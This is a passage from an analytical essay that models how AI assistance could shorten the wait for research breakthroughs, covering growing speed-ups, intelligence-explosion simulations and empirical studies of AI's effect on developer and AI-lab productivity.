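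The largest possible r depends on what the fixed time consists of. If the three fixed months in the biomedical project are three one-month experiments in a row, and better planning makes two of them unnecessary, the maximum-level project takes 1.6 months instead of 3.6. If they are a single three-month wait to see whether a treatment lasts, better planning doesn't shorten it. One of the eight researchers described a project of this second kind, where an effect had to be measured three months after the intervention. A simulation could replace that wait only if people trusted it, and they would need some real three-month results to check it against.

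Amdahl conceded that engineers had overcome earlier bottlenecks in sequential computers, and that it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," he wrote. That record is a reason to doubt any ceiling based on today's methods, especially over several decades. It gives less reason to expect a redesign within five years, since people have to invent and test the new method before it saves any time.

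A forecaster also has to avoid counting redesign or fixed work twice. If S is an estimate of how much sooner the whole breakthrough would arrive, it should already include both, so applying Amdahl's law to it would be a mistake. S leaves both out if it comes from timing people on tasks that AI does well.

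## What if the speed-up starts later or keeps growing?

The basic model applies the full speed-up from today and never changes it. AI that could multiply the pace of research by five may not exist yet, and once it does it may go on improving. To allow for this, replace the constant S with a path S(u), the speed-up at each moment u. In a short interval du, researchers with AI do S(u) × du worth of human work. The work they have done by date t, measured in human-years, is the sum of these pieces:

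W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) du

The breakthrough comes when W(t) reaches T_H. The basic model is the special case where S is constant, so W(t) = St and the breakthrough comes at t = T_H/S. If S(u) is at least one at every moment, W(t) is at least t and AI still cannot delay the breakthrough. If the path of S is independent of T_H, the chance of arrival by date t is E[F_H(W(t))], which is the earlier formula with W(t) in place of tS.

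Survival analysts use the same integral. *Bayesian Survival Analysis Using the rstanarm R Package* (2020) says that when the acceleration factor varies, an analyst has to integrate it rather than multiply time by it. Suppose S starts at 1 and doubles every two years. After six years S is 8, but researchers have done about 20 human-years of work rather than 6 × 8 = 48, so the average speed-up is about 3.4. *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model* (2020) gives the general relation, in which the current factor equals the average factor to date plus t times the rate at which that average is changing. A forecaster who measures today's speed-up from AI and applies it to the whole project is using the current factor in place of the average.

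### A later start

Suppose AI gives no help until an onset date τ and a constant speed-up S after that. Then

T_A = T_H if T_H ≤ τ

T_A = τ + (T_H − τ)/S otherwise

Engineers use a model of this form to test how long products last. In a step-stress test, they raise the temperature or voltage partway through so that the items fail sooner. According to *Statistical inference for Gumbel Type-II distribution under simple step-stress life test* (2021), Goel proposed that raising the stress at time τ multiplies an item's remaining life by a factor, usually less than one. Here the factor is 1/S. Reeder and colleagues derive a matching expression for patients whose risk changes at a known moment, for example when they develop a second illness.

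In the running example, moving the onset from today to year 5 has these effects:

| | Help from today | Help from year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 14.1 years | 16.2 years |
| Median | 10.5 years | 12.6 years |
| Arrived within 3 years | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| Arrived within 5 years | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| Arrived within 8 years | 37% | 20% |
| Arrived within 20 years | 79% | 76% |
| Still waiting after 40 years | 4.2% | 4.4% |

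If the speed-up starts five years late, the chance of a breakthrough by year 5 is the same as with humans alone, and it doesn't reach about 20% until year 8. The chance of a very long wait hardly changes, because a five-year delay makes little difference to a wait of forty years.

Starting the speed-up five years later raises the expected time to a breakthrough by only about two years. The delay adds four years if the speed-up S is fivefold, because five years of work would otherwise have taken one. It adds two and a half years if AI doubles the pace, and nothing if AI doesn't change it. The probability-weighted average is about 2.05 years, or 5 × (1 − E[1/S]). The exact figure is slightly smaller because humans might succeed before AI's help begins.

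The onset date is usually uncertain too. If AI is equally likely to start helping today or in year 10, the expected time to the breakthrough is 16.1 years, almost the same as with a known onset in year 5. But the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 10%, compared with 1% for the known onset, so a forecaster who uses only the average onset date will badly understate the chance of an early breakthrough.

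### A speed-up that keeps growing

Now suppose that S starts at 1 and grows exponentially, so that S(u) = e^(gu). The work done by date t is (e^(gt) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to T_H and solving for t gives

T_A = ln(1 + g × T_H)/g

If S doubles every two years, g is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per year. The second column of this table gives the resulting waits. The third column assumes that S stops growing once it reaches 5. The fourth assumes that S keeps growing but the last fifth of the work is not sped up.

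| Human time | S keeps doubling | S stops at 5 | S keeps doubling, a fifth of the work fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 years | 6.0 years | 6.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 40 years | 7.8 years | 10.3 years | 15.2 years |
| 80 years | 9.7 years | 18.3 years | 25.1 years |

With unlimited growth, doubling the human time adds less than two years to the wait. The effective speed-up depends on T_H even when the path S(u) doesn't, because harder problems last long enough to benefit from better AI. On the same path, the effective speed-up is 2.3 for the 10-year problem and 8.3 for the 80-year one.

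Growth therefore shortens the longest waits most. With the example's lognormal T_H, the middle 80% of waits runs from 9.3 to 43 years for humans alone and from 4.1 to 8.0 years with a speed-up that is certain to double every two years. With that speed-up, the chance of a breakthrough is only 1.3% within three years, since AI starts with no advantage over humans, but 99.4% within ten.

A constant speed-up leaves the exponent of a heavy tail unchanged, while exponential growth changes the kind of tail. If the chance that T_H exceeds t is 10/t, the chance that T_A exceeds t becomes

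10g/(e^(gt) − 1)

once researchers have done at least ten human-years of work. This is 11% at year 10 and 0.3% at year 20. T_H has an infinite mean, but the mean of T_A is about 6.9 years.

This conclusion is fragile because it depends on one assumption about growth, as the last two columns of the table show. Once S stops growing at 5, every further five years of human work takes a year. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the wait is at least a fifth of the human time, so an exceptionally hard problem still takes an exceptionally long time.

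Doubt about whether AI will help at all also restores the late tail. If S has a 30% chance of staying at 1 forever and a 70% chance of doubling every two years, the expected time is 11.4 years, of which 7.2 come from the no-help case. The chance that the breakthrough still hasn't happened after 40 years is 3.7%.

### When the breakthrough is better AI

In these examples AI improves on its own schedule, whatever happens to the problem. If the breakthrough sought is itself better AI, each advance towards it may speed up the rest of the work. S then depends on x, the amount of human-equivalent work already done, rather than on the date. The next small piece of work, dx, takes dx/S(x) years, so

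T_A = ∫₀^(T_H) dx/S(x)

If S rises by 1 for every 2.9 human-years of progress, the wait is exactly the one in the table's second column, because a speed-up that rises in proportion to progress grows exponentially in time. If the feedback is stronger and S doubles with every ten human-years of progress, a 20-year problem takes 10.8 years and a 40-year problem takes 13.5 years. Any problem that humans could eventually solve takes less than 14.4 years, because the integral stays below that limit however large T_H is.

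*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same kind of integral to find how long AI takes to reach a given level of capability during an intelligence explosion. If the integral up to infinite capability is finite, capability in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite. The usual view is that the equation may fit well for a while but must fail before that date.

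Whether feedback accelerates AI progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise this with r, the returns to research effort, which for software is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed, so that doubling software quality doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last; if r is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace; and if r is below 1, they slow down.

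*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the paper warns that experiments might need more and more computing power, useful data might run short, some tasks might resist automation, and training runs can take three months or more. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and says that direct evidence on slow processes, such as training runs, is lacking.

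The growth of S also depends on how AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power. In its model, gains in capability alone don't sustain an intelligence explosion, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding to the population of automated researchers. A forecaster therefore can't predict how S will change just from the growing list of tasks AI can do.

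### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion turns these ideas into a distribution of outcomes. It starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The model then assumes that computing power stays fixed and only software improves.

The result depends on three uncertain quantities. The initial speed-up, described earlier, is 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggested values between 10 and 28, but Forethought chose a lower median to be cautious. The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

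The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. Software recently doubled about every three months, so with an initial speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes about 11 days. After each doubling, the model multiplies the time needed for the next by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much faster progress gets when the number of parallel researchers doubles. With r at 1.2 the next doubling takes about 3% less time. With r at 0.4 it takes 37% more, and at 3.6 it takes 14% less. The model also lowers r by a fixed amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limits of software. A run that starts at the median of 1.2 therefore stops accelerating after about a sixth of the doublings available.

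Forethought uses the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times, running the model for each draw, and counting the results. These are the shares of runs that fit a given amount of overall AI progress into a short period:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

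Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress and computing power for the other half. With computing power fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

Much of the one-year result comes directly from the assumed initial speed-up. If software kept improving at its initial pace, with no feedback and no limits, six years of software progress would fit into one year whenever the initial speed-up was at least 6. The assumed distribution makes that about 60% likely, and twenty years of progress in one year about 17% likely. Both figures are close to the full model's. Over four months, the no-feedback chances are about 21% for six years of progress and zero for twenty, compared with 41% and 12% in the full model. Feedback makes the fast runs much faster over short periods, but over a full year the runs that slow down roughly offset them.

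The estimate of r also depends on several judgements. Forethought started with 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to 4 to reflect gains in capability and improvements made after training, and then lowered it in three steps to 1.2. The threshold for acceleration is 1, so a modest change in any of these judgements could make a typical run slow down instead of speeding up. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

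The basic version also assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once. Earlier AI systems would probably have helped already and made the easiest improvements, leaving less for full automation to add. In a variant, AI begins by adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and its contribution grows over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is then 59%, and the chance of at least ten is 32%. This variant starts from less advanced software, so Forethought also raised r and the distance to the limits. The higher figures therefore don't mean that a gradual start makes an explosion faster. In another variant, AI developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, and the one-year figures barely change.

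### Faster progress without an explosion

When r is below 1, feedback still speeds up progress. In steady growth, and ignoring computing power's other role in running experiments, software grows r times as fast as the research workforce. If AI does the research, that workforce grows at the rate of computing power, g_C, plus the rate of software, g_S. This gives

g_S = r × (g_C + g_S), or g_S = r × g_C/(1 − r)

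Feedback therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* builds this term into an online tool that also lets computing power keep growing and AI researchers become more productive as training runs get larger. With his quick best guesses, software progress is 3.3 times as fast as today's. If software accounts for half of AI progress and the other half continues unchanged, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1, times as fast.

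This result is a constant speed-up that starts later, so the onset formula applies. If full automation came in year 5 and AI gave no help before then, AI progress that would have taken 20 years at the old pace would take about 12. A forecaster who doubts that r exceeds 1 can still use the onset case and doesn't have to choose between an explosion and no speed-up.

### A distribution for the explosion date

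In Forethought's simulation, the inputs drawn for each run fully determine its path. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October 2026, also makes the arrival of ideas random. At a given level of capability, the next idea has a constant hazard, proportional to capability raised to a power ε, and each idea multiplies capability by some factor greater than one. These factors are independent of one another.

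For illustration, Li, Gao and colleagues take central estimates from Chan and colleagues' supplementary materials, which imply an ε of 0.39 and an r of about 1.39. They set the initial pace so that capability would double every 4.5 months if it never accelerated. Without randomness, capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. They also show that this date moves to 19.0 months if the 4.5 months is instead defined as the time the first doubling takes with acceleration included.

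In this model, an explosion is certain if r exceeds 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the sizes of the ideas. Randomness doesn't change that, but it does spread out the possible dates. If each idea adds 1% to capability, the explosion has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months. That range becomes 9.7 to 31.9 months if each idea doubles capability, and 6.9 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten. These last two are the lumpy cases with the 14% and 20% chances of an explosion within a year.

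Acceleration is also harder to recognise when progress is lumpy. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the initial pace and has to decide, with a 5% chance of error, between steady progress and one specified rate of acceleration. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about 10 months before the explosion. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine, which takes 17.3 months and leaves less than two months. A real observer would know neither the starting pace nor the size of each idea, so a long record of a nearly constant S would be weak evidence that S will stay constant.

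Uncertainty about the exponent ε can make the average wait infinite even among the cases where an explosion is certain. Without randomness, the wait is 1/(ε × g), where g is the initial growth rate, so if ε is a tenth as large, the wait is ten times as long. If ε could be any positive value near zero, values around a tenth as large are also about a tenth as likely. Waits of around 10 years, 100 years and 1,000 years therefore each add a similar amount to the average, and so does each further tenfold increase, which makes the total infinite.

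Li and colleagues do not forecast AI development, and their model leaves out limits on computing power and data. Nobody knows what a single "idea" would correspond to in a real laboratory.

In their model, choices about research could also change the path of S. Diverting a fixed half of the automated workforce from improving capability to other work, such as safety research, would delay the explosion from 16.65 months to about 44 but wouldn't prevent it. Preventing it would require diverting a share that grows with capability, reaching 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times. Growth would then be exponential, which is still fast, and we can't tell from these figures alone whether the diverted work would keep up.

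### The time around the loop

An idea can't speed up research until developers have trained and deployed a system that uses it. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on the workforce, capability no longer becomes infinite at any finite date, however large r is. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles every 6.4 months, which is still faster than exponential growth.

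Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering what he calls the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. Each trip adds a finite amount to capability, so reaching infinity by a given date would take infinitely many trips, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten it without limit, and concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

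If a breakthrough requires a finite level of capability, the delay caused by a limit on the speed-up depends on how far away that level is. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by Solomonoff in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, a 32-fold gain takes 4 years instead of just under 3.9, a delay of about six weeks. A thousandfold gain takes about five and a quarter years instead of four.

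## How large is the speed-up in practice, and can it be below one?

A task speed-up is how much faster someone does a piece of work, such as fixing a bug or designing an experiment, while a project speed-up is how much sooner the whole project is finished. In the model, S is a project speed-up because it divides the entire wait for the breakthrough. Most studies instead measure task speed-ups or how much work people produce in a month.

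AI can speed up a researcher's work much more than it shortens the time to a breakthrough. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of a week working as before, and one hour using AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken 41 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so the researcher has doubled their speed. But if nobody needed the dashboard, building it did not bring the breakthrough any closer.

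Studies of tasks usually report the change in time. If AI cuts the time by 20%, the speed-up is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If AI adds 19%, the speed-up is 1/1.19, or 0.84.

### A randomised trial with experienced developers

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, found a speed-up of 0.84 in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers had on average five years of experience with these projects. They listed tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

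The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing longer code. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| | Change in task time with AI | Task speed-up |
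|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI was helping, even after using it throughout the study.

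Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average. One of them, jsdom, reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The AI was also unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

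Several of these conditions are unusual, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on new or unfamiliar projects. The trial is also small and used tools that are now well over a year old. It is better evidence that people can misjudge a speed-up than of how large the speed-up is today.

### Later measurements of developers

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, a speed-up of 1.22, and by 4% for the new ones, a speed-up of 1.04. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

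METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If such tasks made up 30% of a developer's work without AI, and AI saved 4% of the time on the rest, the overall speed-up would be about 1.4 instead of 1.04. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

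METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the experiment is only very weak evidence of how much more. It plans to try other designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments and ones in which each developer uses AI either for everything or for nothing.

Surveys give higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. But questions about the value of their work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. METR had expected this gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but matter less, like the dashboard. The value figures are closer to a project speed-up.

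All these figures are self-reported. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

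### More code, but how much more software?

Company records avoid some of the problems of self-reports. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity, measured by pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

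Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, but other things at the company were changing too. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two other methods, which use only developers who had not yet adopted AI for comparison, give average increases of about 1.14-fold and 1.18-fold, though the 1.18-fold estimate isn't statistically significant. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

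The extra pull requests do not appear to have been made just to meet the target, since they were larger than before and more of them added features or fixed bugs. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI performs poorly in large, mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

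But a team can produce more per month without shortening the wait, since it may have more changes under way at once. At this company, pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. After a developer adopted AI, the average review time for their pull requests rose by roughly a tenth.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, output rose by these multiples:

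| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The last figure leaves out any effect of agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate one because such agents can't release software themselves.

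Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means bottlenecks limit the speed-up even more than under Amdahl's law. A forecaster who took the rise in commits as S would use 2.8, while one who took the rise in releases would use 1.3. Even 1.3 may be too high for software that people want. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces in the study, but the total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them.

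The developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and the data contain little information about the quality of the software. We also can't tell from an increase in releases whether the hardest ones came sooner. But the pattern is a strong reason not to use the speed of writing code as an estimate of S.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Research also depends on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. Better choices reduce the number of experiments a project needs, so the speed-up on the whole project could exceed the speed-up on any single experiment.

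*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability on eight AI research problems. A person or an AI model proposed experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them in every case. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one processor. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts was the baseline. On average, the baseline took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio is closer to S than a count of commits is, because the experiments ran one after another and the ratio measures how soon a given result arrives.

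The factor of 2.3 is still far from a measure of the speed-up on a whole project. It is a geometric mean, but the right mean for the expected time is the harmonic mean, which must be lower because the factors for single problems often differed by orders of magnitude. The researchers also chose problems with quick and reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the factor for the older Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

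The rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. The factor for computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and no human submission did either. This is therefore little evidence about whether AI falls short of people, but it means the test has not measured the kind of idea a breakthrough may need. Everyone also received the problem in advance, so the test didn't measure the ability to choose one.

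### The pace of progress at one AI company

When the breakthrough is better AI, we can try to measure the project speed-up directly by checking whether AI is improving faster. Anthropic tracks this because its safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its own assessment in July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

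METR followed with an outside estimate on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi.

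The 1.9 only approximates S. Some of the acceleration may have causes other than AI, which would make S smaller. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025, whereas T_H assumes no AI help, and this would make S larger. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report two more of METR's reservations. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Anthropic also removed some details from the report, so outsiders can't fully check it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its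 own analysis.

Staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The estimate comes from interviews and informal polls, and it may be too high, as the developers' estimates were in METR's first trial. It could also be roughly right for the tasks the staff had in mind. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on just over half of the work would make the whole project 1.9 times faster.

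In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts gave a median probability of 20% that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029, and 10 superforecasters gave a median of 8%. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, so most of the probability they gave to a tripling came from faster improvement in algorithms, which is what AI researchers would speed up.

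When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the groups moved closer together, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Better scores on day-long tasks hardly changed their views, since many forecasters already expected such scores. These answers came from 18 people soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the same forecasters would think after the results from Anthropic.

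### Can people simply decline AI that slows them down?

All the guarantees in the basic model depend on S being at least one. The usual argument for this is that people can ignore a tool that slows them down. If everyone knew how AI affected their work, cared only about finishing sooner and could choose freely, AI could not delay a breakthrough.

METR's first trial directly tests this argument, because developers who were allowed to use AI on a task could still work without it whenever they expected it not to help. In the recordings that METR labelled, they used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. On average, developers were slower when AI was allowed. Some said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, but those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount.

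Using AI when it slows the work down is not always a mistake. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably prefer an easier two hours to a harder hour and a half. Others may have no choice. He et al. mention that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

AI can also save its user less time than it takes from other people. Suppose a change to a program takes three days to write and two days to get through review. If AI halves the writing time but the extra code doubles the review time, the change takes 5.5 days instead of 5. Each developer is right to think that AI has made them faster, but the speed-up for the project is 0.91. No single developer can fix this by giving up AI, because the review queue would still be there. The company that He and colleagues studied largely avoided this problem by handing much of the reviewing to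 AI. The share of its changes that had to be undone did not rise, though that would not reveal defects that nobody had found.

Errors and false leads are more worrying in research, where nobody may notice them for months. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems doing research could make more mistakes than people and produce far more work that needs checking. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a version of this problem in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check the result and so was more likely to build on a lucky one. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model still reached the experts' scores with less computing time on average, so this weakness need not make AI slower overall.

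AI could delay one breakthrough by speeding up work on others. Some developers told METR that they had begun to choose tasks that suit AI. If researchers do the same, some may leave a problem that AI can't help with to work on problems where it can help. S for the problem they left would then fall below one, even if AI slowed no one's work.

These are good reasons to allow some chance of S below one, but weaker reasons to expect a large slowdown that lasts for decades. People can learn from disappointing results, and the tools have improved. When METR tested ten of the same developers again, its best estimate was a speed-up. Competition also makes a long slowdown less likely, because a breakthrough needs only one group to succeed, and a group that uses AI more carefully can get there first. Competition doesn't help if every group makes the same mistake or depends on the same overloaded reviewers.

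### When S can be below one

Under independence, the formula E[T_A] = E[T_H] × E[1/S] still holds when S can be below one. The expected time therefore falls only if

E[1/S] < 1

AI can increase the expected time to a breakthrough even if the average speed-up is above one, or if AI is more likely to help than to harm. If the speed-up S is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is one, but E[1/S] is 1.33, so the expected time rises by a third.

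In the running example, a small slowdown in some cases removes little of AI's benefit. Suppose that in the 30% of cases where AI made no difference, it makes the whole project take 19% longer, as in METR's trial. The expected time rises from 14.1 to 15.5 years, still far below the 23.9 years for humans alone. AI would have to make the project take about 2.4 times as long in those cases before it stopped reducing the expected time.

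The result can be different if the forecaster is less confident that AI helps. Suppose that S is lognormal with a median of 1.2, and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7. AI then has a 60% chance of speeding the work up and a 40% chance of slowing it down. The average of S is 1.53, so the plug-in estimate is 15.6 years. But for a lognormal speed-up with median m and log standard deviation σ,

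E[1/S] = e^(σ²/2) / m

which here is e^0.245/1.2, or about 1.065. The expected time is therefore 23.9 × 1.065, or about 25.5 years, which is longer than without AI. With this much uncertainty, the median speed-up would have to be above 1.28 for the expected time to fall.

AI nevertheless makes an early breakthrough much more likely. The logarithm of T_A has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.7²), or 0.92, and the median of T_A is 20/1.2, or 16.7 years. The chance of a breakthrough within five years rises from 1.0% to 9.6%, but the chance that it takes more than 40 years also rises, from 12% to 17%. AI raises the chance that the breakthrough has arrived by any given date up to about year 28, and lowers it for later dates. Stochastic dominance therefore no longer holds, and a forecaster can't say in general whether AI raises or lowers the expected harm from a long wait.

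This example assumes that people go on using AI until the breakthrough, however badly it slows them down. It also gives an 11% chance that AI more than doubles the time the project takes, which is far worse than anything in METR's trials. Those cases alone contribute 7.4 of the 25.5 years. The table shows what happens if people respond to a slowdown:

| | Expected time | Arrived within 5 years | Still waiting after 40 years |
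|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 23.9 years | 1.0% | 12% |
| People always use AI | 25.5 years | 9.6% | 17% |
| People give up AI after 5 years if it slows them down | 18.6 years | 9.6% | 8% |
| People never use AI that slows them down | 17.9 years | 9.9% | 7% |

If AI slows people down, giving it up after five years avoids most of the loss. People who work at 0.84 times their normal speed for five years lose only about 0.8 years of work. The expected time to a breakthrough is longer with AI than without it only if bad slowdowns last. The chance of an early breakthrough is almost the same in all three rows with AI, because it depends on the cases where AI helps a lot.

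Dependence between S and T_H can also make the expected time rise when E[1/S] is below one. Suppose the problem is equally likely to need 10 or 40 years of human work, and AI doubles the pace if it is easy but slows the work to 0.8 times the normal pace if it is hard. Then E[1/S] is 0.875, which would cut the expected time from 25 years to 21.9 if S and T_H were independent. But here the easy problem takes 5 years and the hard one 50, so the expected time rises to 27.5 years, even though the chance of a breakthrough within five years rises from zero to one half.

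## Which forecasts use this model, and how well do they use it?

Two published forecasts estimate how long progress would take without AI, then divide that time by a speed-up. One is about superintelligent AI, and the other is about a quantum computer that could break today's encryption. The forecasters published their inputs, so we can check both forecasts against the basic model's assumptions.

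### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote AI 2027's takeoff forecast in April 2025. They supposed that an AI company would have a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning AI that matches the best human coder at AI research tasks, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. They then forecast three further milestones:

- a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers
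- a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than any human
- artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task

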